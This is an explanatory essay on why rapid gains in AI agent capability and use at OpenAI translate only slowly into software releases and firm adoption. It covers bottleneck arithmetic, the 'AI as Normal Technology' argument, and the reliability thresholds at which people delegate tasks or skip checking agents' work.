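
| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' working time per OpenAI researcher | 11-fold | May to October 2026 |
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks at OpenAI | 23% to 46% | March to October 2026 |
| OpenAI's pace on its version of the ECI | 16.4 points a year | Since August 2025 |
| US firms using AI | 18% to 22% | Eight months |

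Agents' working time doubled about every six weeks, and by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day. Yet OpenAI's models improved only slightly faster than the public frontier. They gained 16.4 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is about 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the public frontier.

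Software development outside the AI companies shows a similar pattern, with the amount of code growing much more than the number of finished products. In July 2026, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer had doubled. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), downloads did not rise to match.

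The share of firms that use AI is growing more slowly still. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses the Census Bureau's survey, in which the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising in a straight line, half of all firms would use AI in almost five years. If it followed an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, that would take about three and a half years. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies' revenue was growing in the spring at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year.

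Adoption and revenue can diverge this much because the survey counts a firm once, whether it uses one chatbot or a thousand agents. Revenue keeps multiplying if existing customers use AI more. For example, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from $1,500 to $2,400 in one month.

### Why half a job limits the whole

Suppose a job takes ten hours, five of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest still takes five, so the job takes five and a half hours and goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by

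1/((1 − f) + f/s)

The unassisted half of this job used to take 50% of the time and now takes 91%. In its September report, OpenAI predicted a similar shift in research, with the hardest tasks to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the main bottlenecks. It said computing power might also become a greater constraint.

This could explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding were about 36% of the work behind each release, making it 2.8 times as fast (the upper figure of 180%) would raise releases by 30%, with everything else unchanged. That share is plausible, since someone also has to decide what to build, review it, test it and persuade people to use it. The calculation assumes that more code means faster coding, which may not be true.

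The same formula implies that the gains grow as AI takes on more of the job. Here AI speeds up the share in the top row tenfold:

| Share of the job | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the whole job | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.1× | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |

Giving AI the first quarter of the job adds 0.3 times the original speed, while giving it the last quarter adds 6.9 times. Productivity figures could therefore disappoint for a long time and then rise sharply, but only if AI can eventually do nearly all of the job. If a tenth of the work always needs a person working at the old speed, the job can never go more than ten times as fast as before.

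### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some of the work will stay slow for a long time. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting those products adopted across the economy. Methods can improve very fast while adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, largely because factories had to be redesigned around electric motors.

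They could still expect AI to have gradual effects even if METR's exponential continued for years, and the figures for releases and adoption fit that expectation so far. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites them, among others, in cautioning that it is unclear how far benchmark gains raise productivity, because AI is difficult to fit into real workplaces. The paper proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes on capital such as computing power.

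Some of the slow steps are physical. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* argues that AI is most useful where feedback is quick and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and much less useful for curing cancer, where living systems take years to respond to an experiment. It cites the Manhattan Project, in which the scientists at Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. If the scientists had worked for free, the project would have saved at most 4%, though it could not have built the atomic bomb without them.

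Trust can also be slow to develop. When Claude Mythos Preview set its autonomy record, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argued that such a record alone would not persuade American companies to hand over control.

The main reply is that smooth improvement can change behaviour abruptly once an agent becomes reliable enough to be worth using. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the person does the task anyway. With OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, delegating would take 3.3 hours on average, which is longer than doing the task by hand. With October's 46%, it would take 2.6 hours. People could therefore go from delegating none of these tasks to delegating all of them, even though each would take only 13% less time on average. This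 is one possible explanation for why OpenAI's agent use soared while its pace changed only modestly.

Programmers reported a change of this kind in late 2025. Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up much harder coding problems. Wiblin recounted that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October but had completely reversed his view two months later.

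A larger jump could come when people no longer need to check the work. If briefing takes 20 minutes of that hour and checking takes 40, a person who stops checking can hand out three times as many tasks. If a missed error takes 40 hours to fix, skipping the check saves time overall only when the agent succeeds more than about 98% of the time. If the fix takes 400 hours, that threshold rises to about 99.8%.

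These thresholds are consistent with part of what each side expects. Errors in a prototype do little harm, so software can change suddenly, while hospitals and power grids may wait years for the same models to become reliable enough. If models reach the thresholds for thousands of jobs at different times, the economy will change gradually even though each job changes fast. It would be evidence against the normal-technology view if one general improvement in reliability brought models past the thresholds for many kinds of work at once.
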